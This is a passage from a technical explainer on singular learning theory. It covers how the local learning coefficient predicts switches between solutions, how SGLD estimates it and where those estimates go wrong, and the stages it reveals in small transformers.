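For the loss w², the integral of e^(−nw²) is exactly √(π/n), and its negative logarithm is ½ ln n minus a constant, which matches the formula. The region with the lowest F holds the most probability, and a gap of 4.6 in F between two regions means odds of about 100 to 1.

The loss term grows in proportion to n and the LLC term only with its logarithm. With few examples the simpler solution wins, and with enough examples the more accurate one does. If solution B has a lower loss than solution A but a higher LLC, the leading terms are equal when

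n / ln n = (LLC gap) / (loss gap)

For a loss gap of 0.001 and an LLC gap of 20, the right-hand side is 20,000, so the two solutions tie near n = 248,000.

| Examples (n) | B's gain from lower loss | B's cost from higher LLC | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 184 | A |
| 100,000 | 100 | 230 | A |
| 248,000 | 248 | 248 | tie |
| 300,000 | 300 | 252 | B |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 276 | B |

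Near the tie, the odds change abruptly, from 100 to 1 against B to 100 to 1 in its favour within about 10,000 further examples, or 4% of the total. If the average loss is around 2.0, the switch lowers it by only 0.05%, which would be hard to see on a loss curve, while the LLC jumps by 20. Halving the loss gap to 0.0005 moves the tie to about 527,000 examples. The smaller terms matter less in this example. A difference of 1 in multiplicity shifts the tie by about 2,700 examples, and a difference of 10 in the constants shifts it by about 11,000.

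Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested such a prediction in a tiny network whose local learning coefficients they could derive exactly. The formula predicted one crossing at about 600 examples, and in their posterior samples the switch occurred somewhere between 600 and 700 examples.

In larger networks the formula may be much less accurate, because it holds only in the limit of unlimited data. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that at realistic data sizes its errors can be very large when a network has many weights, and that the degeneracy has to be exact. For example, the loss 0.0001w² + w⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates when the tolerance ε is small enough, but that requires ε below about 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to about a hundred million examples.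 At 248,000 examples the landscape behaves as if λ were 1/4, and a crossing calculated from the true LLC would be in the wrong place.

The theorem also assumes independent examples and a technical condition that holds when some setting of the weights reproduces the true data distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data.

### When the losses are equal

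In grokking, the memorised answers and the general method both fit the training data, so the switch does not lower the training loss. The nL terms cancel, and the gap in free energy is (LLC gap) × ln n, which has the same sign for every n above 1. If the general method has an LLC 20 lower than memorisation, the gap is 165 with the roughly 3,830 training pairs that Nanda and colleagues used, giving odds of about 10⁷¹ to 1 in favour of the general method.

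That preference is in place from the first training step, because the formula doesn't include training time, and n, the size of the data set, doesn't change during the run. The leading terms could explain why a network ends up with the general method, but not why it first spends thousands of epochs with the memorised answers. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the LLC, which ranks the competing solutions, and the optimiser's dynamics, which determine when the network moves between them.

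The smaller terms could reverse the preference. A solution loses probability if the landscape around it curves sharply, and 500 directions that are each twice as sharply curved would lower its log probability by 173, enough to cancel the 165. A difference like that is quite possible in a network with many thousands of weights. Even then, the theory would predict a switch as the data set grew, whereas in grokking the data set stays the same.

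Weight decay is a further problem for this account. In Bayesian terms it acts as a prior that favours small weights, and a prior affects only the constant in the formula, which the argument drops. Yet Nanda and colleagues' network never grokked without weight decay. There is also a mismatch in the loss, because Cullen and colleagues use the loss on the fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's LLC is defined for the loss over all possible data, where memorisation does badly and isn't a minimum.

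The theory also allows equal-loss switches outside grokking, because any fall in the LLC at constant loss lowers the free energy. Hoogland and colleagues observed the LLC falling during parts of training in small transformers, and they call a full theoretical account of these periods an open problem. When someone is monitoring a network, a change in the LLC in either direction could therefore be a sign of a switch. The LLC should rise when the network reaches a lower loss by becoming more complex, and fall when it finds a simpler way to achieve the same loss.

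### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly cover stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. This is the main objection to using the theory on neural networks. The theorem describes what happens as the amount of data grows, whereas a loss curve shows what happens over training steps.

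Training also differs from the posterior in which solutions it can reach. The posterior covers all regions at once, but a training run has a single set of weights that has to move from one region to another, so it may never reach a solution that holds nearly all the posterior probability. This happened in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where none of the gradient-descent runs made the switch they had confirmed in the posterior. They suggest it is more plausible that a switch seen in training would usually have a Bayesian counterpart. Their analysis found a counterpart for most of the switches they saw in training and was inconclusive for two.

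One reply starts from the fact that gradient descent on random batches is roughly gradient descent plus noise. If the noise were Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, the result would be Langevin dynamics, whose long-run distribution is proportional to e^(−βL). That is a posterior with β in place of n. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) point out in *Almost Bayesian* that an earlier proof that ordinary gradient descent approximates a posterior assumed bowl-shaped minima, which neural networks generally lack.

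Hennick and De Baerdemacker drop that assumption and model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They find that the long-run distribution in a region is a posterior modified to give more weight to places the optimiser can easily reach. Their derivation treats the LLC as constant across the region, which they say tends to hold away from transitions, so it describes a network better between switches than during one.

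*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how weights move along the set where the loss is zero. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, this set is again a cross. On the arm where w₁ is 0, the loss rises quadratically to either side and the LLC is 1/2. On the arm where w₂ is 0, it rises as a fourth power and the LLC is 1/4. If the weights start on the arm with the higher LLC, noise keeps knocking them slightly off it and the gradient pushes them back. Because the loss rises less steeply nearer the crossing, these corrections also push the weights towards the crossing on average, with a force of 2 divided by their distance from it. Once the weights reach the crossing, they move onto the arm with the lower LLC and stay there.

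This produces a delayed switch between solutions of equal loss. Under that force, the squared distance to the crossing falls by an average of 2 per unit of time, so weights that start at distance z take an average time of z²/2 to reach it. One unit of time is 1/η² training steps, where η is the learning rate. For a distance of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the average wait is 5,000 steps, and the loss stays close to zero throughout.

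For general landscapes, Larsson's result only identifies the likely motion on each set of zero-loss weights with the same LLC and multiplicity. It does not prove that the training process converges to that motion or that the separate pieces join into one path. The result also requires the loss to be an analytic function, which rules out networks that use the common ReLU activation. It requires noise that is equal in all directions, unlike batch noise, which even vanishes when a network fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. Nanda and colleagues' network had no batch noise because every step used the full training set. Larsson's framework can include weight decay, which adds a pull towards smaller weights that is separate from the pull towards a lower LLC.

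The other reply is empirical. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, under different settings. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum led to lower estimated LLCs (estimates that rely on sampling weights near the trained ones) and to higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Larger learning rates and smaller batches also make training noisier, so this is what one would expect if noise pulls networks towards degenerate solutions. It is weaker evidence about silent switches, because a preference for low-LLC solutions across separate runs doesn't establish that any single run jumped from one solution to another.

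*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link between the theory and the stages of ordinary training conjectural. In practice, researchers use the theory to make predictions. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe modelling training as idealised Bayesian learning, deriving what should happen at a transition, and checking for it in networks trained in the usual way.

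## How is the learning coefficient estimated, and how accurate is the estimate?

Nobody can directly measure the volume of low-loss weights around a real network. If the loss rises quadratically in 1,000 directions, halving the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^500, so weights picked at random almost never land inside. The method that Lau and colleagues introduced works with an average loss instead. It samples weights near a checkpoint, favouring those with a low loss, and computes

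estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of examples and β is a setting, usually 1/ln n. If many nearby weights do almost as well as the checkpoint, the difference is small and so is the estimate.

### Why an average loss gives the exponent

The sampler is designed to visit weights w with probability proportional to e^(−nβL(w)), which is the Bayesian posterior with nβ in place of n. When the multiplicity is 1, the volume law implies that the density of weight space at a loss ε above the minimum is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Multiplying this by e^(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution for ε with mean λ/(nβ), so nβ times the average excess loss is λ.

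Single-weight losses confirm this. If a density is proportional to e^(−g(w)) and g grows steadily in both directions, integration by parts shows that the average of w × g′(w) is 1. For the loss w², g is nβw² and w × g′(w) is 2nβw², so nβ times the average loss is 1/2. With d such directions, the total is d/2. For the loss w⁴, w × g′(w) is 4nβw⁴, so nβ times the average loss is 1/4.

These two results hold for any value of nβ, but the estimate for the loss w₁²w₂² depends on nβ because its volume has a logarithmic factor. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that a perfect sampler would return 0.43 instead of 1/2 at nβ = 10,000 when a Gaussian of standard deviation 2 confines the weights.

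Watanabe proved that the estimate becomes unbiased as n grows if β is proportional to 1/ln n and the samples come from a bounded region around a minimum. With n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/ln n, nβ is about 72,400, so an LLC of 100 corresponds to an average loss only 0.0014 above the checkpoint's.

### Running the sampler

The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the checkpoint w₀ and repeats one update many times:

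new w = w − (η/2) × nβ × (gradient of the loss on a batch) + (η/2) × γ × (w₀ − w) + √η × noise

The gradient term moves the weights towards a lower loss, and the noise term adds a fresh Gaussian random number to each weight. The γ term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, because the LLC describes only the nearby landscape. The step size η scales all three terms.

A run of updates is called a chain. Its average loss rises at first, because the weights start at the checkpoint and take time to spread out. Researchers discard this early part, the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest. They use the batch losses already computed for the gradients, so each step takes about as much computation as a training step. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of a language model with about 3 million weights. These estimates took around 200 GPU hours across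 the whole training run.

SGLD computes gradients on small batches, which saves a lot of compute but gives up the guarantees of exact samplers. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared it with MALA, a slower algorithm that computes gradients on all the data and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. On a small network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two gave nearly identical estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

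### What each setting does to the answer

The pull γ keeps the chain local, but it also competes with the loss. For a direction in which the loss is a × w², the sampled weights have variance 1/(2nβa + γ). The direction therefore contributes ½ × 2nβa/(2nβa + γ) to the estimate, instead of its true 1/2:

| Steepness a | nβ | Contribution with γ = 1 | Contribution with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72,400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
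| 0.0001 | 72,400 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 21.7 | 0.489 | 0.151 |
| 0.0001 | 21.7 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

A strong pull hides shallow directions, and a small nβ hides even fairly steep ones. Hoogland and colleagues used the combination in the third row with γ = 100 for their two-layer language model. They replaced n/ln n with m/ln m, where m is the batch size, here 100, because a larger nβ requires smaller steps and therefore much longer chains to explore the same region. The smaller nβ also reduces noise, since an error of 0.001 in the average loss changes the estimate by only 0.02 when nβ is 21.7, compared with 72 when nβ is 72,400. However, the estimate then describes a coarser region, because at nβ = 21.7 an LLC of 20 corresponds to an average loss 0.92 above the checkpoint's.

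Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. Steps that are too large inflate the estimate. For example, if γ is negligible, the same quadratic direction contributes 1/(2 − ηnβa), which is 0.526 when ηnβa is 0.1 and 1 when ηnβa is 1. If ηnβa is 2 or more, each step overshoots the minimum by at least as much as the previous one, and the loss grows without limit.

If the steps are too small, the chain doesn't reach its final spread during the run, and the estimate is too low. The same step size can be too small for one direction in a network and too large for another. Suppose a model has two directions with steepness 1 and 0.0001, and nβ is 72,400, γ is 1 and the step size η is 10⁻⁶. The steep direction contributes 0.519, slightly more than the correct 0.5. The shallow direction contributes only 0.067 after 10,000 steps, so the total is 0.59 when the LLC is 1. The step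 size can rise by a factor of at most 28 before the steep direction diverges.

Lau and colleagues therefore recommend lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. In their tests on large networks, they discarded the first 90% of each chain. To detect steps that are too large, they calculate how often MALA would have accepted the chain's steps and aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. A lower value indicates numerical error.

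These effects make absolute estimates hard to interpret. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1.9 million weights and estimated its LLC at around 1,000, compared with about 930,000 for an ordinary model of that size. With their settings (400 steps, γ = 100, η = 10⁻⁵ and 60,000 training examples), a quadratic direction of steepness 0.001 would contribute about 0.02 instead of 0.5. Some of the gap between 1,000 and 930,000 is surely due to real degeneracy, but some may be due to shallow directions that the chains could not explore.

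### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one, so the sampler can reach weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. The average excess loss can then be negative, which makes the estimate negative too.

Cai calculates the estimate for a loss that falls linearly with gradient g. The sampled weights settle downhill of the checkpoint, and the estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ. With g = 0.001 and γ = 100, this is −52 when nβ is 72,400 and −0.000005 when nβ is 21.7. The settings that suppress negative estimates therefore also suppress shallow directions.

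Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator throughout training anyway, and report that the estimates are stable if γ is large enough. As precedents, they cite Lau and colleagues, who recovered the known value for a nearby minimum when they started from trained weights, and Chen and colleagues, who obtained reliable estimates throughout training in their tiny network. Hoogland and colleagues choose the settings by a grid search on the final checkpoint, then test them on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge earlier. They want γ as small as possible without letting the chains escape to a better solution.

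Even at a true minimum, Watanabe's theorem does not include the pull, because it assumes a bounded region. Lau and colleagues proved that the method estimates the leading terms of a free energy that includes the pull. They conjecture, but did not prove, that the coefficient in this free energy equals the LLC for suitable γ.

### Checks against exact values

There is also no proof that SGLD samples the right distribution around a degenerate minimum. For the loss w⁴, an update without noise or pull multiplies w by 1 − 2ηnβw². If ηnβ = 0.01 and |w| > 10, each step lands farther out on the opposite side. A chain that starts at the minimum with nβ = 72,400 typically stays within about 0.1 of it, so in practice it would not get that far. But a convergence proof has to rule out such escapes over unlimited time. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that standard convergence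 theorems for SGLD assume conditions that fail for deep linear networks with more than one layer.

Deep linear networks are nevertheless the main test case, because mathematicians have computed their learning coefficients exactly. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices, with nothing nonlinear in between. It can represent only what a single matrix can, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate because many different weights give the same product, as in the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)².

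Furman and Lau found that SGLD estimates closely matched the theoretical values for networks of up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues tested 54 to 100 random networks in each of six size classes, and found that the estimates stayed accurate when sampling started from weights found by ordinary training. The largest class needed a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and chains of 50,000 steps, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps for the smallest, and some chains still diverged.

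This evidence is weaker than it looks because the theoretical value was the lowest LLC among all the network's global minima, while the sampler started from a randomly generated one. The true LLC at that minimum could have been higher, and then an estimate that matched the theoretical value would have been too low.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing minima whose exact LLC they knew. They tested "special" minima, which have the lowest LLC the network allows, in networks of up to about 100 million weights. They also tested "generic" minima, which are usually less degenerate, but could calculate their LLC only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. They compared five samplers over a range of step sizes, with 100 test problems and chains of 50,000 steps.

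At special minima in large networks, every sampler could reach an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two adaptive versions, which adjust each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients, were accurate over a wider range and gave less scattered estimates, as expected if steep and shallow directions need different step sizes. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the version based on the RMSProp optimiser because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum by orders of magnitude.

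The errors depended on whether a minimum was generic or special, which is more worrying for detection. In small networks, SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic minima but consistently too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were systematically too high at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Two momentum-based samplers did best overall on these small networks, but nobody knows whether that holds for generic minima in larger networks.

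Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. That rule fails for the loss w⁴, where it would give 1/2 but the LLC is 1/4. In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) derive exact LLC values for the matrices that determine where an attention head attends. These values could provide a more realistic test, but they have not yet compared a sampler's estimates with them.

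Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on single attention heads of a four-layer language model, where no exact value is available. The RMSProp version gave consistent LLC curves over training, but SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious sign of a problem.

### Estimating without a baseline

Cai's 2026 proposal estimates λ from the variance of the sampled losses, a method the statistician Toru Imai proposed in 2019. In the gamma distribution above, the excess loss has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)² also gives λ. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so this method doesn't need the loss at the checkpoint as a baseline.

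Batch noise makes the method hard to use on neural networks, because the loss varies from batch to batch even at fixed weights, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies that variation. Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several fresh batches at each sampled set of weights, measures the noise from the variation among them, and subtracts its contribution. One test used the loss w², an nβ of 10,000, noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 and 64 evaluations per sample, so the noise should add 6.25 to the estimate. The uncorrected method returned 6.83 and the corrected one 0.58, close to the 0.55 that Cai calculated for that step size.

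Cai then trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits and measured them throughout training:

| Epoch | Training loss | Standard estimate | Variance estimate, uncorrected | Variance estimate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks while the corrected variance rose. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance.

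The corrected numbers are still not LLCs. On a straight slope, the variance estimate is +(nβ)²g²/γ, the same size as the error in the standard estimate but with the opposite sign. The slope could therefore account for part of the disagreement early in training, when the standard estimate rose and the variance estimate fell. Cai repeated the measurement with four values of the pull strength γ and found the early fall and late rise in 19 of 20 cases, but the rise disappeared when he removed the linear part of the loss. He treats the method as a diagnostic that depends on the chosen scale, and he has tested it on only one kind of neural network.

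### Comparing checkpoints

Because absolute values depend so much on the sampler settings, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between models in a shared context, with the same settings for each. The difference between the estimates at two checkpoints is the useful quantity for detecting a silent switch. It has to exceed the spread between repeated chains, and the ordering of the checkpoints by estimate should stay the same when the settings change.

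Using the same sampler settings for two checkpoints can still rank their LLCs in the wrong order. Suppose the loss around checkpoint A rises in 10 directions of steepness 1, and the loss around checkpoint B rises in 16 directions of steepness 0.0001. Their LLCs are 5 and 8. With nβ at 72,400, a perfect sampler returns 5.0 and 7.5 when γ, the strength of the pull toward the checkpoint, is 1, but 5.0 and 1.0 when γ is 100. Someone who used only γ = 100 would conclude that the network had become simpler between A and B, when it had become more complex.

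The sampler's error can also change when a network switches mechanisms. If the network moved from a generic minimum to a special one, the errors that Hitchcock and Hoogland found would exaggerate the fall in the LLC, because SGLD underestimates the LLC at the special minimum and the adaptive samplers overestimate it at the generic one. The estimates would still rank the two minima correctly, but the size of the drop would be unreliable. Two minima with equal LLCs could also appear to differ for the same reason.

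Hoogland and colleagues fix the random seed so that every checkpoint uses the same noise and batches, which gives smoother LLC curves. They found that this barely changed the curves except towards the end of training. But any error from that particular noise is then shared between checkpoints, so a smooth curve doesn't show how much the estimates would vary with another seed. Measuring that variation takes repeated runs with different seeds.

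Ranking LLCs correctly is easier than estimating their values accurately. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often pairs of estimates had the same order as the true LLCs, and the adaptive samplers did well even at step sizes too small for accurate values. This is encouraging for comparing checkpoints, but their pairs came from different networks, whose LLCs may differ much more than those of two checkpoints from one training run.

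## What stages does the learning coefficient reveal in small transformers?

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers and used the shape of the curve to divide each run into stages. They then searched the networks for changes in behaviour or structure that coincided with those stages.

### Turning a curve into stages

The larger network is a language model with about 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. It was trained for 50,000 steps to predict the next token in text from the Pile, a large public data set. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many words are split into several tokens.

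The smaller network, which includes MLPs, has about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains pairs (x, y), where y is x times a hidden slope plus some noise, and the network has to predict the next y. After (2, 6.1) and (−1, −2.9), a good prediction for x = 1.5 is about 4.5. In the actual task, x is a list of numbers, each with its own slope. Every sequence has new slopes, so the network can't store them in its weights and has to infer them from the examples.

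To find the stage boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates. They calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, because the LLC changes more slowly later in training. They placed a boundary at each plateau, where the slope is zero. If the curve only flattens briefly and then continues in the same direction, they still count this as a plateau when the slope comes within a set tolerance of zero. The boundaries therefore depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance, but the procedure needs no further judgement once these are chosen.

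It produced five stages for the language model (LM) and five for the regression model (LR):

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position and common short phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Starts to form the induction circuit |
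| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Completes the induction circuit |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts without using the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples in the sequence |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse still on large inputs |
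| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing found |

Four of the eight boundaries are turning points, where the LLC switches between rising and falling. The other four (LM1–LM2, LM4–LM5, LR1–LR2 and LR3–LR4) are pauses, so they depend on the tolerance. With a stricter tolerance, LR3 and LR4 might merge into a single long decline.

The stages were largely consistent across training seeds. With five seeds, stages LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, although LM5 split further in three runs, and the regression model went through the same five stages with little variation.

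For the regression model, LLC estimates from repeated sampling runs had an average standard deviation of 4.2, so the difference between two independent estimates would have a standard deviation of about 5.9. The LLC falls by more than seven times that amount in LR4 and about twice that in LR3, but rises by less than that in LR5. Smoothing over many checkpoints and the agreement between seeds make the fall in LR3 more credible than this comparison alone suggests.

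### What the language model learned

In LM1 the language model learned which tokens tend to follow which. Hoogland and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) in the training data. The mismatch was smallest around the end of the stage, at only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. Deleting the network's information about token positions barely affected the loss before that point, but did affect it afterwards. During LM2, the network became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens, compared with ordinary text at the same position.

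The induction circuit formed in two overlapping steps. Over LM3 and LM4, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. In LM4, two heads in the second layer began attending to earlier occurrences of the current token, which completed the circuit. In-context learning, measured as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, appeared at the same time. On the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel, for example, the network improved at predicting the pieces of the name "Dursley" after its first appearance.

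Hoogland and colleagues used the weights to compute composition scores, which measure how strongly a second-layer head reads from the directions a first-layer head writes to. By this measure, the heads that would form the induction circuit started to connect near the beginning of LM2, thousands of steps before this was visible in their attention patterns or the network's outputs. Researchers could pick out those connections only because they knew which heads mattered in the finished network.

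The order of these stages was partly predictable from earlier work. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had found that fully trained models with no attention layers learn bigrams, and that models with one layer learn skip-trigrams, patterns that link the current token with one further back. The two-layer model passed through similar steps before learning induction. The earlier work did not predict the fall in the LLC during LM3.

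That fall is small, about 3% of what the LLC had gained until then, and depends on how it is measured. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, re-estimated the curve with several other data sets and a slightly higher nβ (30 instead of 23). The fall was deeper on scientific abstracts and flattened out on children's stories, code and languages other than English. On some data it ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. They think the change in nβ is the more likely cause of the shifted boundaries. A monitor that raised an alarm at every fall in the LLC could therefore catch or miss LM3 depending on a setting that nobody has a principled way to choose.

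A one-layer language model reached its best match with bigram frequencies at step 900, the same checkpoint as the two-layer model. The LLC had been rising until then in the two-layer model, but in the one-layer model it had been falling since step 400. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why it fell. The direction of the LLC curve therefore doesn't identify what a network has learned.

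They also found no significant change in LM5, even though the loss fell by 0.34, nearly as much as in LM4. They used a limited set of measures and say they may have missed other developments. Wang and colleagues later found that several heads changed function between step 8,500 and the end of training, a period that includes all of LM5.

### A regression model that gets simpler and more fragile

The regression model first learned to ignore the examples and predict values near y = 0, the best guess without examples because positive and negative slopes are equally likely. Around the end of LR1, its mean squared prediction reached a minimum of 0.1, below the task's noise variance of 0.125. Hoogland and colleagues also trained networks on fixed sets of tasks, whose average slopes were not exactly zero. At their closest, those networks' predictions were nearer to the average task than to zero,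 so the networks had learned what a typical task looks like. In LR2, the regression model learned to use the examples, and its loss fell by 2.21.

The LLC then fell by 56.4 over LR3 and LR4, a third of what it had gained. These stages lasted 280,000 steps, more than half the run, but the loss fell by only 0.12, less than 5% of its total fall. The network kept improving on typical sequences, but from LR3 onwards its in-context learning got worse on inputs drawn with more than three times the usual variance, a decline the loss did not show.

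During the same period, many weights in the network's layer normalisation shrank to zero. Layer normalisation rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each number by a learned scale weight and adds a learned bias. In the final layer normalisation, just before the output, a large fraction of the scale weights shrank to zero, as did many of the output weights, so the network's predictions came to depend on only a few of each token's 64 numbers. In LR4 the shrinkage spread to earlier layers, especially to the normalisation before the first attention layer. The researchers used neither weight decay nor dropout, so something else in the training procedure must have favoured this simplification.

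A collapse like this can lower the LLC a lot. Suppose ten later weights each multiply the same number, and the solution requires the product of the scale weight and each later weight to have a particular value. Those ten requirements contribute 5 to the LLC. If a solution doesn't use the number, the scale weight is zero, so the ten later weights can change freely without affecting the output. The loss rises only if the scale weight moves away from zero, so the contribution is 1/2.

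In theory, this reduction requires the scale weight to be exactly zero. But with a scale weight of 0.01, changing a reading weight by δ raises the loss by only about 0.0001δ², which barely affects the sampler when nβ is small. The estimated LLC can therefore fall when weights become small without reaching zero, even if the exact LLC hasn't changed.

Other parts of the network simplified too. Near the end of LR2, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token and its position) began to occupy fewer dimensions. Several attention heads settled into patterns that did not depend on the input, such as always attending to earlier x values. When a head never attends to certain tokens, some of its weights have no effect. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC, but they have not established this, and they may have missed other contributors.

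It is hard to tell whether the network adopted a new algorithm in LR3 and LR4 or simplified its old one. Its answers to large inputs changed, so it wasn't just computing the same function with simpler weights. But a network can also lose robustness by specialising its existing method. For example, estimating a slope involves division, which a network can only approximate. Training might improve that approximation for ordinary inputs and worsen it for large ones without changing the overall method. The growing dependence on fixed attention patterns and a few dimensions fits this account, since both are ways to handle a narrower range of inputs with fewer components.

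Deciding between the two would require someone to work out the algorithm before and after the change, which Hoogland and colleagues did not do. By the definition used here, the circuit clearly changed, but a change of algorithm remains unproven. (Related experiments offer a cleaner comparison, because the researchers there knew both the general regression method and the specialised one that replaced it.)

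Hoogland and colleagues did not expect these stages from the theory. According to the free energy formula, regions with a lower LLC have lower free energy at equal loss, but an idealised Bayesian learner would not have been in the more complex region to begin with. They suggest that the delay in reaching the simpler region comes from a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training. Falling complexity had a precedent in experiments, since Nanda and colleagues had seen memorised answers disappear during the cleanup phase of grokking.

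### Would curvature have found the same stages?

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, the usual measures of curvature, in the regression model. These measures revealed only one of the model's four stage boundaries. Curvature rose with the LLC at first but began falling around step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising for another 20,000 steps. Curvature and the LLC both fell in the first part of LR3. Around step 120,000, curvature began rising again while the LLC kept falling.

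The turn in curvature at step 20,000 may reflect a real event rather than an error. Layer normalisation in the earlier layers begins to collapse about halfway through LR2, which could change the curvature. The LLC curve does not separate this collapse from the rest of the stage. Nobody has tested this explanation.

In the language model, Wang and colleagues found that the Hessian trace revealed the LM1–LM2 and LM3–LM4 boundaries but not LM2–LM3, where the LLC starts to fall. After LM4 the trace continued to rise, although the LLC had nearly levelled off. They considered their estimates of the Hessian's rank inconclusive because the results depended heavily on the cut-off for counting an eigenvalue as zero.

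Curvature, measured by the trace of the Hessian, is still a useful cross-check on the LLC. A standard method estimates the trace without building the full Hessian, whose size grows with the square of the parameter count. Hoogland and colleagues' argument that LLC estimation scales better than computing the full Hessian therefore doesn't apply to the trace. Wang and colleagues describe the compute needed for the two estimates as comparable, and they found the trace easier to tune. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many nearby points, so the two estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

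### Measuring one attention head at a time

The LLC of a whole network can stay the same while two of the network's parts exchange functions, so Wang and colleagues introduced refined LLCs. In the weight-refined version, the sampler varies the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The data-refined version measures the loss on a different data set, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two to estimate how much a particular head matters for a particular kind of data.

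Refined LLCs do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. For the loss (ab − 1)², the whole network has an LLC of 1/2 because a change in a can compensate for a change in b. Fixing either weight prevents this, so each weight has a refined LLC of 1/2, and the two add up to 1. For the loss w₁²w₂², the whole network also has an LLC of 1/2 at the point where both weights are zero. But if w₁ is fixed at zero, w₂ has no effect on the loss and its refined LLC is 0. A fall in one head's refined LLC therefore doesn't mean that the whole network has become simpler.

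Wang and colleagues computed these curves for the 16 heads of the two-layer language model. They also classified the heads without using the curves, by replacing each head's output with its average and noting which predictions worsened most. Two were previous-token heads, two were induction heads and one attended mainly to the current token. The other eleven were mostly involved in predicting multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. Heads of the same type had similar refined LLC curves, and automatic clustering based only on the curves recovered the types.

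In the second layer, heads with a higher final LLC tended to memorise more multigrams. Heads with a lower LLC could be described by simple rules, such as copying or closing brackets. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information a component stores, at least for heads within one network.

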